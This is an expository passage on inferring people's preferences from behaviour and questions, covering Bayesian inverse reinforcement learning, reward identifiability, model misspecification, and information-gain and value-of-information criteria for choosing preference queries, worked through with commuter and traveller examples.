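Forgetting causes a different kind of error. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who apply the softmax rule to their own beliefs, which may be wrong because their memory has decayed. In its simulated maze, an agent can look into a room to see an object and must then turn towards the matching object at the far end of a corridor. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability m. An agent with m = 0 looks once and goes straight to the goal. With m = 0.7, it sometimes forgets and goes back to check, and with m = 1 it turns at random without looking.

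An ordinary softmax model would treat the detours as noise and give the agent a low β. Zhu and colleagues instead track many guesses about m and about what the agent currently remembers, giving more weight to those that make its actions probable. After 100 steps, the average error in m was 0.0087. An assistant trained with these estimates mostly did not intervene with agents that had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told those with almost no memory which way to go.

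The agents were simulated, and the estimation method was given the maze's exact rules, the correct form of memory loss, and the agent's goal of reaching the matching object. An assistant that was unsure of the goal would have to work out whether someone who turned the wrong way had forgotten the object or wanted to go somewhere else.

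## What behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward

Bayesian IRL, unlike maximum entropy IRL, assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, so an assistant can calculate the entropy of that distribution as it observes more choices. The entropy usually falls at first, but it often levels off above zero because several reward functions can predict the same behaviour.

### A distribution over reward functions

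Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the softmax rule for the probability of each choice. For a reward function R, let Q\*(s,a) be the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the prior:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(βQ\*(sₜ,aₜ)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(sₜ,a))]

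The soft Bellman equations assume that the person will keep making mistakes, whereas Q\* assumes that all later choices will be perfect. The method also assumes that the person is not experimenting and that their policy does not change.

In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, a person keeps returning to a state where the best action leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two other states 30% of the time. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this. The posterior, which is the distribution over rewards after observing the behaviour, can include all three explanations.

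The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample it with a random walk through the space of reward functions. They tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using one simulated person who had not finished learning the best policy and another who looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was much closer to the true rewards than the estimate from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 algorithm.

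An assistant that has to act before it knows the reward function needs only the average reward function under its current beliefs. For a fixed policy, expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so the policy's average total across the possible reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the best policy for the average reward function also has the smallest expected loss.

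### What remains after unlimited data

Suppose a commuter can take a direct train to work or change at a junction, where there is only one onward train. The direct train is worth 0, the train to the junction is worth r₁ and the onward train is worth r₂. A reward one step later counts γ = 0.9 times as much, so the junction route is worth r₁ + 0.9r₂. If this total is 1 and β is 1, the commuter takes the junction route 73% of the time.

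Many pairs of rewards give a total of 1. The commuter may mildly like the first train (r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0), love it and hate the onward train (r₁ = 10, r₂ = −10), or like only the onward train (r₁ = 0, r₂ = 1.11). Suppose the assistant gives a probability of one quarter to each of these three cases and to indifference, where both rewards are zero and the commuter is equally likely to take either route.

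If the commuter is not indifferent, unlimited data eliminate only the fourth possibility and leave log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the commuter is indifferent, no uncertainty remains. The average is 1.19 bits, so observed journeys convey at most 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits on average about the reward function R. In general, unlimited data reveal the policy π exactly and leave an average uncertainty of H(R|π).

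A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if different values of it always produce different data distributions. If there are finitely many candidate reward functions, the reward is identifiable exactly when H(R|π) = 0.

Differential entropy is a poor guide to identifiability when rewards are continuous. Suppose that, under the assistant's prior, r₁ and r₂ are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that unlimited data would determine r₁ + 0.9r₂ exactly but nothing more. As data accumulate, the differential entropy of the pair falls towards minus infinity, but the standard deviation of r₂ falls by only about a quarter.

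The prior can also make an assistant confident without evidence. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0 about 10⁴³ times the probability density of r₁ = 10, r₂ = −10. The commuter's behaviour is equally probable under both, so the data never change this ratio.

### Rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described potential shaping, a general way to change rewards without changing the best policy. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole journey, each intermediate Φ cancels out, because entering the state adds it and leaving subtracts it. The total rewards of all journeys with the same start and destination therefore change by the same amount. If Φ is 10 at the junction and 0 elsewhere, the commuter's rewards change from r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0 to r₁ = 10, r₂ = −10.

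Behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example of a tight connection that works half the time, catching it was worth +4 and missing it −4. A traveller for whom these outcomes are worth +100 and −100 would behave the same way, because both gambles average zero and the softmax model uses only the average.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits a given policy under the maximum causal entropy model. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces the policy π and has v as its soft value function:

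R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Behaviour determines the first term but gives no information about v. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has nk numbers. Because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, the policy determines n(k − 1) of these numbers and leaves n free. If each turn in the Pittsburgh road network had its own reward, even perfect knowledge of how taxi drivers behave would leave about 300,000 numbers undetermined, one for each road segment. Ziebart and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only a few features.

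Setting v to zero everywhere gives R(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s), which describes a person who ignores the future and whose reward for each action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that they take it. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained this way. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint, called a normalisation, to select one of the reward functions that fit. The constraint makes the answer unique but adds no evidence about what the person wants.

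Economists had long known of the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 work and to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where behaviour also gives no information about the rewards of situations the person never reaches.

### A second environment

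The difference between the two reward functions doesn't matter for predicting the same commuter on the same railway, but it matters when conditions change. If the commuter's office moves to the junction, the journey is worth 1 under the first reward function and 10 under the second. Similarly, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that captures only their old rules predicts their new behaviour badly.

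Observing the same person under different conditions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that on some days the commuter is more impatient and has a discount factor of 0.8. If r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, the junction route is still worth 1, so its share stays at 73%. If r₁ = 10 and r₂ = −10, the route is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and its share rises to 88%. The two shares give two equations with only one solution for r₁ and r₂.

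Cao and colleagues prove the general result by subtracting their formula under one set of conditions from the same formula under the other, which cancels the unknown reward function. This leaves one linear equation for each action in each state, with two unknown values per state. If the discount factors or the effects of actions differ enough between the two sets of conditions, the solution is unique up to an added constant, and so is the reward.

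A deadline can have the same effect. With one step left, a person's choices reflect only the immediate rewards and the known value of where they end up. Earlier choices also reflect later rewards, so comparing the two separates present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this determines the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the person's actions can lead to sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

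The equations can also magnify small errors. If the assistant sees 1,000 journeys with each discount factor and the commuter takes the junction route on 73% of them both times, the difference between the two estimated values has a standard error of 0.1. To find r₂, the assistant divides this difference by the gap between the discount factors, which is also 0.1, so the standard error of r₂ is about 1, as large as the commuter's whole preference for the junction route.

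Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that observations from several environments can guarantee that a learned reward carries over to new ones, even if part of that reward remains undetermined. The proof requires the transition probabilities in the observed environments to be linearly independent.

### Wants and mistakes

These results assume that the observer knows how the commuter's wants lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still has to find the right pair among all those with p(R) = π.

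Behaviour does not rule out any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the resulting risk in terms of regret, which is how far a policy's total reward falls short of the best achievable. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

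An observer who allows β to be negative can't tell likes from dislikes from behaviour alone. A commuter with β = 1 who values the junction route at 1 takes it 73% of the time. So does a commuter who values it at −1 but has β = −1, and so tends to choose what they dislike. Any planner p has an opposite planner −p that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) then produce the same behaviour in every environment. If the prior gives such pairs equal probability and rules out a reward of zero everywhere, at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the reward function always remains.

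### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The second commuter seems a contrived explanation, so we might expect Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs a description of an object. A million 7s have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its shortest program.

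Given any pair that fits the person, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function and output the policy π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Short programs can also use π to build pairs that fit. One combines a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything, which describes a person who wants nothing. Another has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. This person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. If the planner instead takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward for whatever the person does is −1, the pair describes a person who dislikes everything they do.

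Each of these pairs takes only slightly more bits to describe than π, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both signs of the true pair takes only a short program, so the reversed pair is also about as simple as the true one.

The true pair of planner and reward probably takes much longer to describe than the degenerate pairs, because it must specify how biased the person is in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and person. Behaviour alone does not determine these sizes, since cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the true pair is longer as a conjecture supported by such examples. If they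 are right and the extra judgements take even 100 bits, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs by a factor of about 10³⁰.

The argument is weaker because complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, so someone could design a language in which one symbol stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a reward function take few bits. The exact number matters, because a gap of 20 bits between a pair and its opposite corresponds to odds of about a million to one. Their theorem does not determine which of the two is simpler.

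Changing the measure of complexity helps less. Counting running time as well as program length does not exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes the three simplest cases, but a combination that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

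Physics has a similar ambiguity, because someone could replace the usual laws and initial conditions with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people think this shows that laws of nature are unknowable. Physicists who used such a law would still predict the same observations, whereas an assistant that attributes the opposite wants to a commuter will act in the opposite way. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing beliefs and desires to people in order to predict them, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett described, from attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them, as an assistant does. The simplest way to predict people's behaviour may be useless for satisfying their preferences.

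### What normative assumptions add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People infer one another's wants every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

The softmax rule with a positive β is one such assumption. It supplies the missing bit by excluding the commuter who tends to choose what they dislike. But some people do habitually take the worse route, and the rule excludes them too.

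Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help identify their reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money, or to lose it to Bob because she hopes to seduce him. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low, she seems to want Bob to win. But this conclusion assumes that the observer correctly understands what each part of the procedure represents, which would be hard to work out for a human brain.

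Another possibility is to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how wrong a model can be before the learned reward function becomes misleading. They consider an observer with unlimited data who picks a reward function that would produce the observed policy if the model were correct. One test is whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter test is whether it ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse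 and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ordering matters |
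|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |
| Perfect choice | None | Fails even when the model is right |

An inferred reward can rank options correctly and still lead to bad decisions under uncertainty. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a traveller, whose choice probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% depend only on the routes' rank. An assistant that assumes the softmax rule with β = 1 would infer values of 0, −0.51 and −0.92, relative to the best route. It would therefore choose an even chance of the best or worst route, which it values at −0.46, over the certainty of the middle one. The traveller values that gamble at 5 and the middle route at 9.

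None of the models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of chance events. Skalse and Abate expected small errors of this kind to produce a nearly correct ordering, but left the question open.

### Small errors and large distances

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even tiny errors in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can lead to a reward function that ranks policies very differently. To show this, they needed a measure of distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards does not work, because doubling every reward changes the list but not what the person wants.

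Their distance, a version of a measure called STARC, compares two reward functions in three steps. The first replaces each function with the one that has the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it by potential shaping, moving reward between chance outcomes, or both. The second divides the rewards by the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. The third takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means that the two functions order policies identically, and 1 means that they order them in reverse. Most pairs have a distance close to 0.5. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret from pursuing one reward function when the other is true, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

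Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. For example, suppose the commuter discounts by 0.9 and takes the junction route 73% of the time, but the assistant assumes 0.89. Rewards of r₁ = 179 and r₂ = −200 fit the data perfectly under this assumption, since 179 − 178 = 1. Under the commuter's real discount factor, the route would be worth 179 − 180 = −1. The assistant would recommend the direct train, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards would be 1.

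An assistant that is wrong about the odds can also infer the wrong reward. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between the slow train and a tight connection that works 50% of the time, but the assistant believes it works 51% of the time. If the slow train is worth 0, the assistant could explain the indifference with rewards of +490 for catching the connection and −510 for missing it. At the real odds, those rewards make the connection worth −10.

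Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. A commuter who takes the junction route 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to one who takes it 49.9% of the time, but telling them apart would take a huge number of journeys. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which the policy changes smoothly with the rewards can rule out such reversals. In this example, however, the junction route is worth only 0.004 more or less than the direct train. The distance is 1 because it measures regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, however small that gap is.

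### How much the worst case matters

The theorems require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so one counterexample breaks it. The discount-factor counterexample needs rewards about 200 times as large as the preference it reverses. An assistant that picked the smallest rewards consistent with the data would instead choose r₁ = 0.56 and r₂ = 0.50, which make the junction route worth 1.005 under the real discount factor, an error of 0.005.

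Skalse and Abate acknowledge this limitation. If the true reward function almost certainly belongs to a restricted set, such as simple reward functions, and the learning method chooses from the same set, a guarantee that holds within the set holds for the true reward function with high probability. But the restriction is another assumption about the person, and the person's behaviour may not show that it is wrong.

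Skalse and Abate still regard their results as a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want. They recommend testing learned reward functions carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data. Experiments support some of this concern. Skalse and Abate report that Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied IRL with many models from behavioural psychology in 2021 and found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the models more accurate reduced the errors.

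An error in the model can also undo the benefit of a second environment. Suppose the commuter's rewards are r₁ = 10 and r₂ = −10, and the assistant sees shares of 73% and 88% when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8. If the assistant believes that the second discount factor is 0.85, it infers r₁ = 19 and r₂ = −20. More journeys would make the assistant more certain of these values, and it could never detect the mistake from the commuter's choices, because the wrong model fits both shares exactly.

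## Choosing questions by how much the answer will tell

An assistant that just watches the commuter sees only the choices the railway offers. If it can ask questions, it can also learn about journeys that nobody has taken, for example by asking whether the commuter would board the first train if the journey ended at the junction. A commuter who enjoys that train would say yes, while one who likes only the onward train would be indifferent.

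Nobody will answer every possible question, so the assistant has to choose which ones to ask. The usual criterion is expected information gain, the mutual information between the reward function and the answer. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging experiments by this kind of measure.

### Two ways to calculate the gain

Let R be the unknown reward function, q a question and Y its answer. The gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about R:

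I(R;Y|q) = H(R) − Σ p(y|q) H(R|Y = y)

Mutual information is symmetric because it is the average logarithm of p(R|y)/p(R), which Bayes' rule makes equal to p(y|R)/p(y). The gain is therefore also the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy left once the reward function is known:

I(R;Y|q) = H(Y|q) − Σ p(R) H(Y|R,q)

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the traveller's objective to price or scenery and considers them equally likely. It could offer a cheap, dull route and an expensive, scenic one. A traveller who cares about price picks the cheap route 90% of the time, and one who cares about scenery picks it 10% of the time. The assistant could instead offer two routes with the same price, one with a better view. A traveller who cares about price then chooses at random, while one who cares about scenery picks the better view 90% of the time. The assistant could also offer the same train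 from two platforms, in which case both kinds of traveller choose at random.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the reward is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and dull, or expensive and scenic | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Same price, different views | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Same train, different platforms | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

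The answer to the platform question is unpredictable but tells the assistant nothing about the objective, as with the earlier choice between identical itineraries. The first formula gives the same result. Either answer to the first question leaves the assistant 90% sure of one objective, so its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The platform question leaves it at 1 bit.

The second formula is much easier to compute. With 1,000 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, the first formula requires 2,000 updated distributions over reward functions, while the second requires only the current one. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used the second formula in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to build an algorithm called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It looks for questions where each possible reward function predicts the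 answer confidently but the predictions differ.

In practice, researchers usually draw M reward functions at random from the current distribution and estimate the gain as

(1/M) Σ P(y|Rᵢ) log₂ [P(y|Rᵢ) / p̄(y)], summing over answers y and samples i

where p̄(y) is the average of P(y|Rᵢ) over the samples. If four sampled reward functions give the answer "A" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, the estimated gain is 0.29 bits.

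Houlsby and colleagues applied BALD to classification and to pairwise comparisons, using a choice model with normal noise. On the classification data sets, every other method they tried needed more labelled examples on average to reach the same accuracy. Choosing examples by the entropy of the answer alone did badly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points, but it matched BALD on many real data sets, which the researchers took as a sign that those data sets contained little noise. The second term matters when answers are noisy, as human choices often are.

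The method can also ignore unknown quantities that are unimportant. Suppose the assistant does not know how careful the traveller is, and offers a train that is better in every respect than the alternative. A careful traveller would pick the better train 95% of the time and a careless one 55% of the time. The answer gives 0.17 bits about the traveller's carefulness but none about their objective. If the assistant averages over carefulness before it calculates the entropies, the question scores zero. Knowing how careful the traveller is would help the assistant interpret later answers, but a criterion that considers only the next question does not count this benefit.

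### Near-identical options

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a different criterion for robots in 2017, called volume removal. The idea is to choose the question whose answer will eliminate the largest part of the space of possible reward functions. An answer y multiplies the weight of each reward function by P(y|R), which reduces the total weight from 1 to p(y). The expected amount removed is therefore

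Σ p(y)(1 − p(y)) = 1 − Σ p(y)²

With two options, this is largest when the assistant considers both answers equally likely. The platform question therefore removes half the total weight, as much as the choice between cheap and scenic. But it removes half the weight of every reward function, so rescaling restores the original distribution.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with identical options always maximises volume removal. They argued that the method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at a suboptimal question. Even then, the options could be hard to tell apart. If a robot knows only that a person wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second, a robot using volume removal might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A perfect answer would eliminate half the range, but a real person can hardly see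 the difference.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain instead of volume removal, and tested both criteria on simulated and real people. The simulations covered four tasks: a simple linear system, a car sharing a road with another car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 reward functions at random, chose questions from 500,000 candidates, and simulated the answers with the softmax rule. They measured how closely the learned reward weights matched the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. Allowing the answer "About Equal" helped volume removal, but information gain still did better.

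The study with real people had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Participants first ranked the features of the task, a step meant to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each criterion, without knowing which criterion had chosen each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

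Participants found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants could not tell apart. After those two tasks, the researchers showed each participant one trajectory optimised for the reward learned from each set of questions. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory from the information gain questions (p < 0.05).

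The last comparison is the most relevant because it tested the learned rewards against people's own judgement rather than against the model. But the study was small and did not include randomly chosen questions, so it does not show how much either criterion improves on asking at random. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method also relies on its model of the person to predict which questions will be easy.

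### When to stop, and how many to ask at once

Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so these methods choose one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues showed that an assistant choosing this way needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best series to collect a fraction 1 − ε of its information, or at most three times as many for 95%. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question never conveys more after other answers than it would have conveyed before them.

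In the earlier example with four objectives and a traveller who answers correctly 73% of the time, the first question set price and speed against scenery and quiet. After one answer, asking it again would provide 0.13 bits on average, down from 0.16 the first time. A question that sets price and scenery against speed and quiet would still provide 0.16, so the assistant should ask that one next.

Diminishing returns also provide a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, the assistant should stop as soon as no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. Asking more questions cannot raise the gains above the penalties, because the gains can only shrink. The theory does not determine how many bits a minute of the traveller's time is worth, so someone has to decide.

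Choosing questions one at a time can be slow, because the program has to update its beliefs and search again after every answer. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, report that participants in an earlier study had complained about the wait. They instead choose several questions at once, which also allows several people to answer in parallel. Taking the questions with the highest individual gains would produce near-duplicates, so they select batches that are both informative and varied. In the traveller example, asking the first question twice conveys 0.28 bits, while asking the two different questions conveys 0.32.

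### Asking people to compare reward functions

The options in a question can be reward functions instead of trajectories. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017. It treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it, and assumes only that the function leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues turned this into a series of questions. For each question, the designer picks the best reward function from a small set, which is chosen to maximise information gain.

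In their example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight during testing, so she does not notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and it later books one. The active method would instead ask her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One leads the program to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

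Asking a designer to compare suboptimal options too can reveal much more than asking only for the best one. If a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of 100 reward functions, the answer conveys at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Pairwise comparisons could establish the complete ranking, which conveys up to log₂ 100! ≈ 525 bits.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-buying task with 20 features and on a small navigation task, simulating the designer's answers. They measured the regret of acting on the learned reward in environments that the designer had not seen. As few as five small questions, even random ones, brought regret below that of the original method. Choosing questions by information gain reduced regret further, and its advantage over random questions grew as uncertainty fell.

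### Answers that change no decision

Mindermann and colleagues measured regret as well as entropy, and the two can diverge. Suppose an assistant is booking one journey for a new traveller. The hill line is cheaper and faster than the canal line, so most people value it at 10 points, whether they care about price or speed, and the canal line at 6. But one traveller in ten gets sick on the hill line's bends, and for them it is worth −50.

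The assistant can ask one question, which the traveller will answer truthfully. If price and speed are equally likely to be the traveller's objective, asking which one they care about yields 1 bit, but the answer cannot change the booking. Asking whether they get travel sick yields only 0.47 bits, but it raises the average value of the booking from 6 points to 9.6. Without the answer, the assistant books the canal line, worth 6 points, because the hill line is worth 4 on average. With the answer, it can book the hill line if the traveller won't get sick and the canal line otherwise.

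Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information:

VOI(q) = Σ p(y|q) max E[V(a)|y] − max E[V(a)], with each maximum over actions a

The travel sickness question has a value of 3.6 points, while the other question has a value of zero even though it conveys twice as many bits.

Houlsby and colleagues argued against the obvious alternative, choosing questions by the value of information, because it usually takes a lot of computation and requires knowing in advance what decisions the answers will inform. An assistant that expects to book journeys on many different lines for years would benefit from knowing whether the traveller cares more about price or speed.

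Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a compromise: measuring information about the difference in reward between policies rather than about the whole reward function. Their example is a robot that collects food for a person and has time for only one of two trips. Both trips collect the cherry and neither collects the pear. One collects the apple and the other the corn, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

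Suppose the robot's uncertainty about each food's value is normal with variance 1, and people's ratings have normal noise with the same variance. A rating of any food gives 0.5 bits of information about the reward function. A rating of the apple or the corn gives 0.21 bits about which trip is better, and a rating of the cherry or the pear gives none.

For larger problems, their algorithm samples several reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference. They chose not to measure information about which policy is best, because this would require a distribution over all possible policies, and because it matters little which of two almost equally good policies is better.

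They tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings, they measured the regret of the resulting policy:

| How the program chose questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

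Information gain about the reward did no better than random questions here, because it spread its questions along the whole corridor, while the new method concentrated on the parts its candidate policies would reach. But in a driving task the difference between the two kinds of information gain was small, and in a few standard robot simulations the new method did worse than random questions. It also took up to 40 hours to run in the corridor tasks, compared with 2 or 3 hours for the others. The experiments used only simulated feedback.

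The method learned better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. Lindner and colleagues caution that the method may be a poor choice when the reward function has to work in other environments. For example, if the commuter's office moves to the junction, an assistant that asked only about the old journey might not know how much the commuter likes the first train.

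Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose what matters. The designer specifies a function f(R,R′) that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. The program then asks the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from its updated beliefs will be most similar on average. After answer y, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of drawing the pair R and R′ by P(y|R)P(y|R′)/p(y)². Averaging over answers cancels one factor of p(y), so the score of a question is

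Σ E[P(y|R) P(y|R′) f(R,R′)] / p(y), summing over answers y

where the expectation is over the current beliefs. The program can therefore compare questions without updating its beliefs for each possible answer. Ellis and colleagues show that a suitable choice of f gives the ordinary information gain as a special case.

In the booking example, f could be 1 if both reward functions recommend the same line and 0 otherwise. At first, two randomly drawn reward functions agree 82% of the time. Asking about travel sickness raises this to 100%, while asking about price or speed leaves it unchanged. This f counts serious and trivial disagreements equally, so a designer who cares about the stakes would have to build them into f.

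The function can also compare reward functions in the situations where people will eventually use them. For example, a designer could ask people about a simulated robot but choose the questions whose answers would best predict preferences about the real one. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over ordinary information gain in learning rewards that transfer to a new setting.

### Learning while acting

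So far, asking a question has been separate from acting on the answer. An assistant that learns by trying options has to consider both how good each one is and how much it would learn by trying it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit," a slang term for a slot machine.

Suppose the traveller's usual train satisfies them half the time. There is a 20% chance that a new train would satisfy them 75% of the time, and an 80% chance that it would satisfy them only 25% of the time. One good journey on the new train would raise its expected satisfaction rate only to 46%, so the assistant would still book the usual one. The value of information from a single trial is therefore zero, and an assistant that looks only one step ahead never tries the new train. But two good journeys would raise the expected rate to 60%, and the first trial provides 0.12 bits of information about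 which train is better. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use a similar example to show that choosing by one-step value of information can fail forever.

Measuring information about the whole reward function fails in a different way. In another of their examples, a shop can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer always takes their favourite, so showing everything is best and there is nothing useful to learn. Suppose a program adds a bonus for information about the customer's preferences. Once it learns the favourite, it hides that product to find the second favourite, then hides both to find the third, and so on. Say the favourite is worth 1 point, the second favourite ½, the third ⅓, and so on. With 1,000 products and a bonus of 0.15 points per nat, the program would show more than 200 inferior selections before stopping.

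Russo and Van Roy's own method, information-directed sampling, measures only information about which action is best, A\*. It chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the lowest information ratio:

Ψ = (expected regret)² / I(A\*;Y)

The ratio measures how much squared regret the program incurs per unit of information it gains. In one example, exactly one of 1,024 items is valuable, and a program can test any group of items at once. Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, tests items one at a time and has a ratio of 129 at the start. Information-directed sampling tests half the items at once, which gives the same expected reward but a ratio of 1.44. It finds the item in 10 steps, while Thompson sampling can need about a thousand.

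The ratio also limits total regret. The regret at step t is √(Ψₜgₜ), where gₜ is the information gained about A\*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regret over T steps is at most √(ΣΨₜ · Σgₜ). The total information gained cannot exceed the initial entropy of A\*, so

expected total regret ≤ √(Ψ̄ H(A\*) T)

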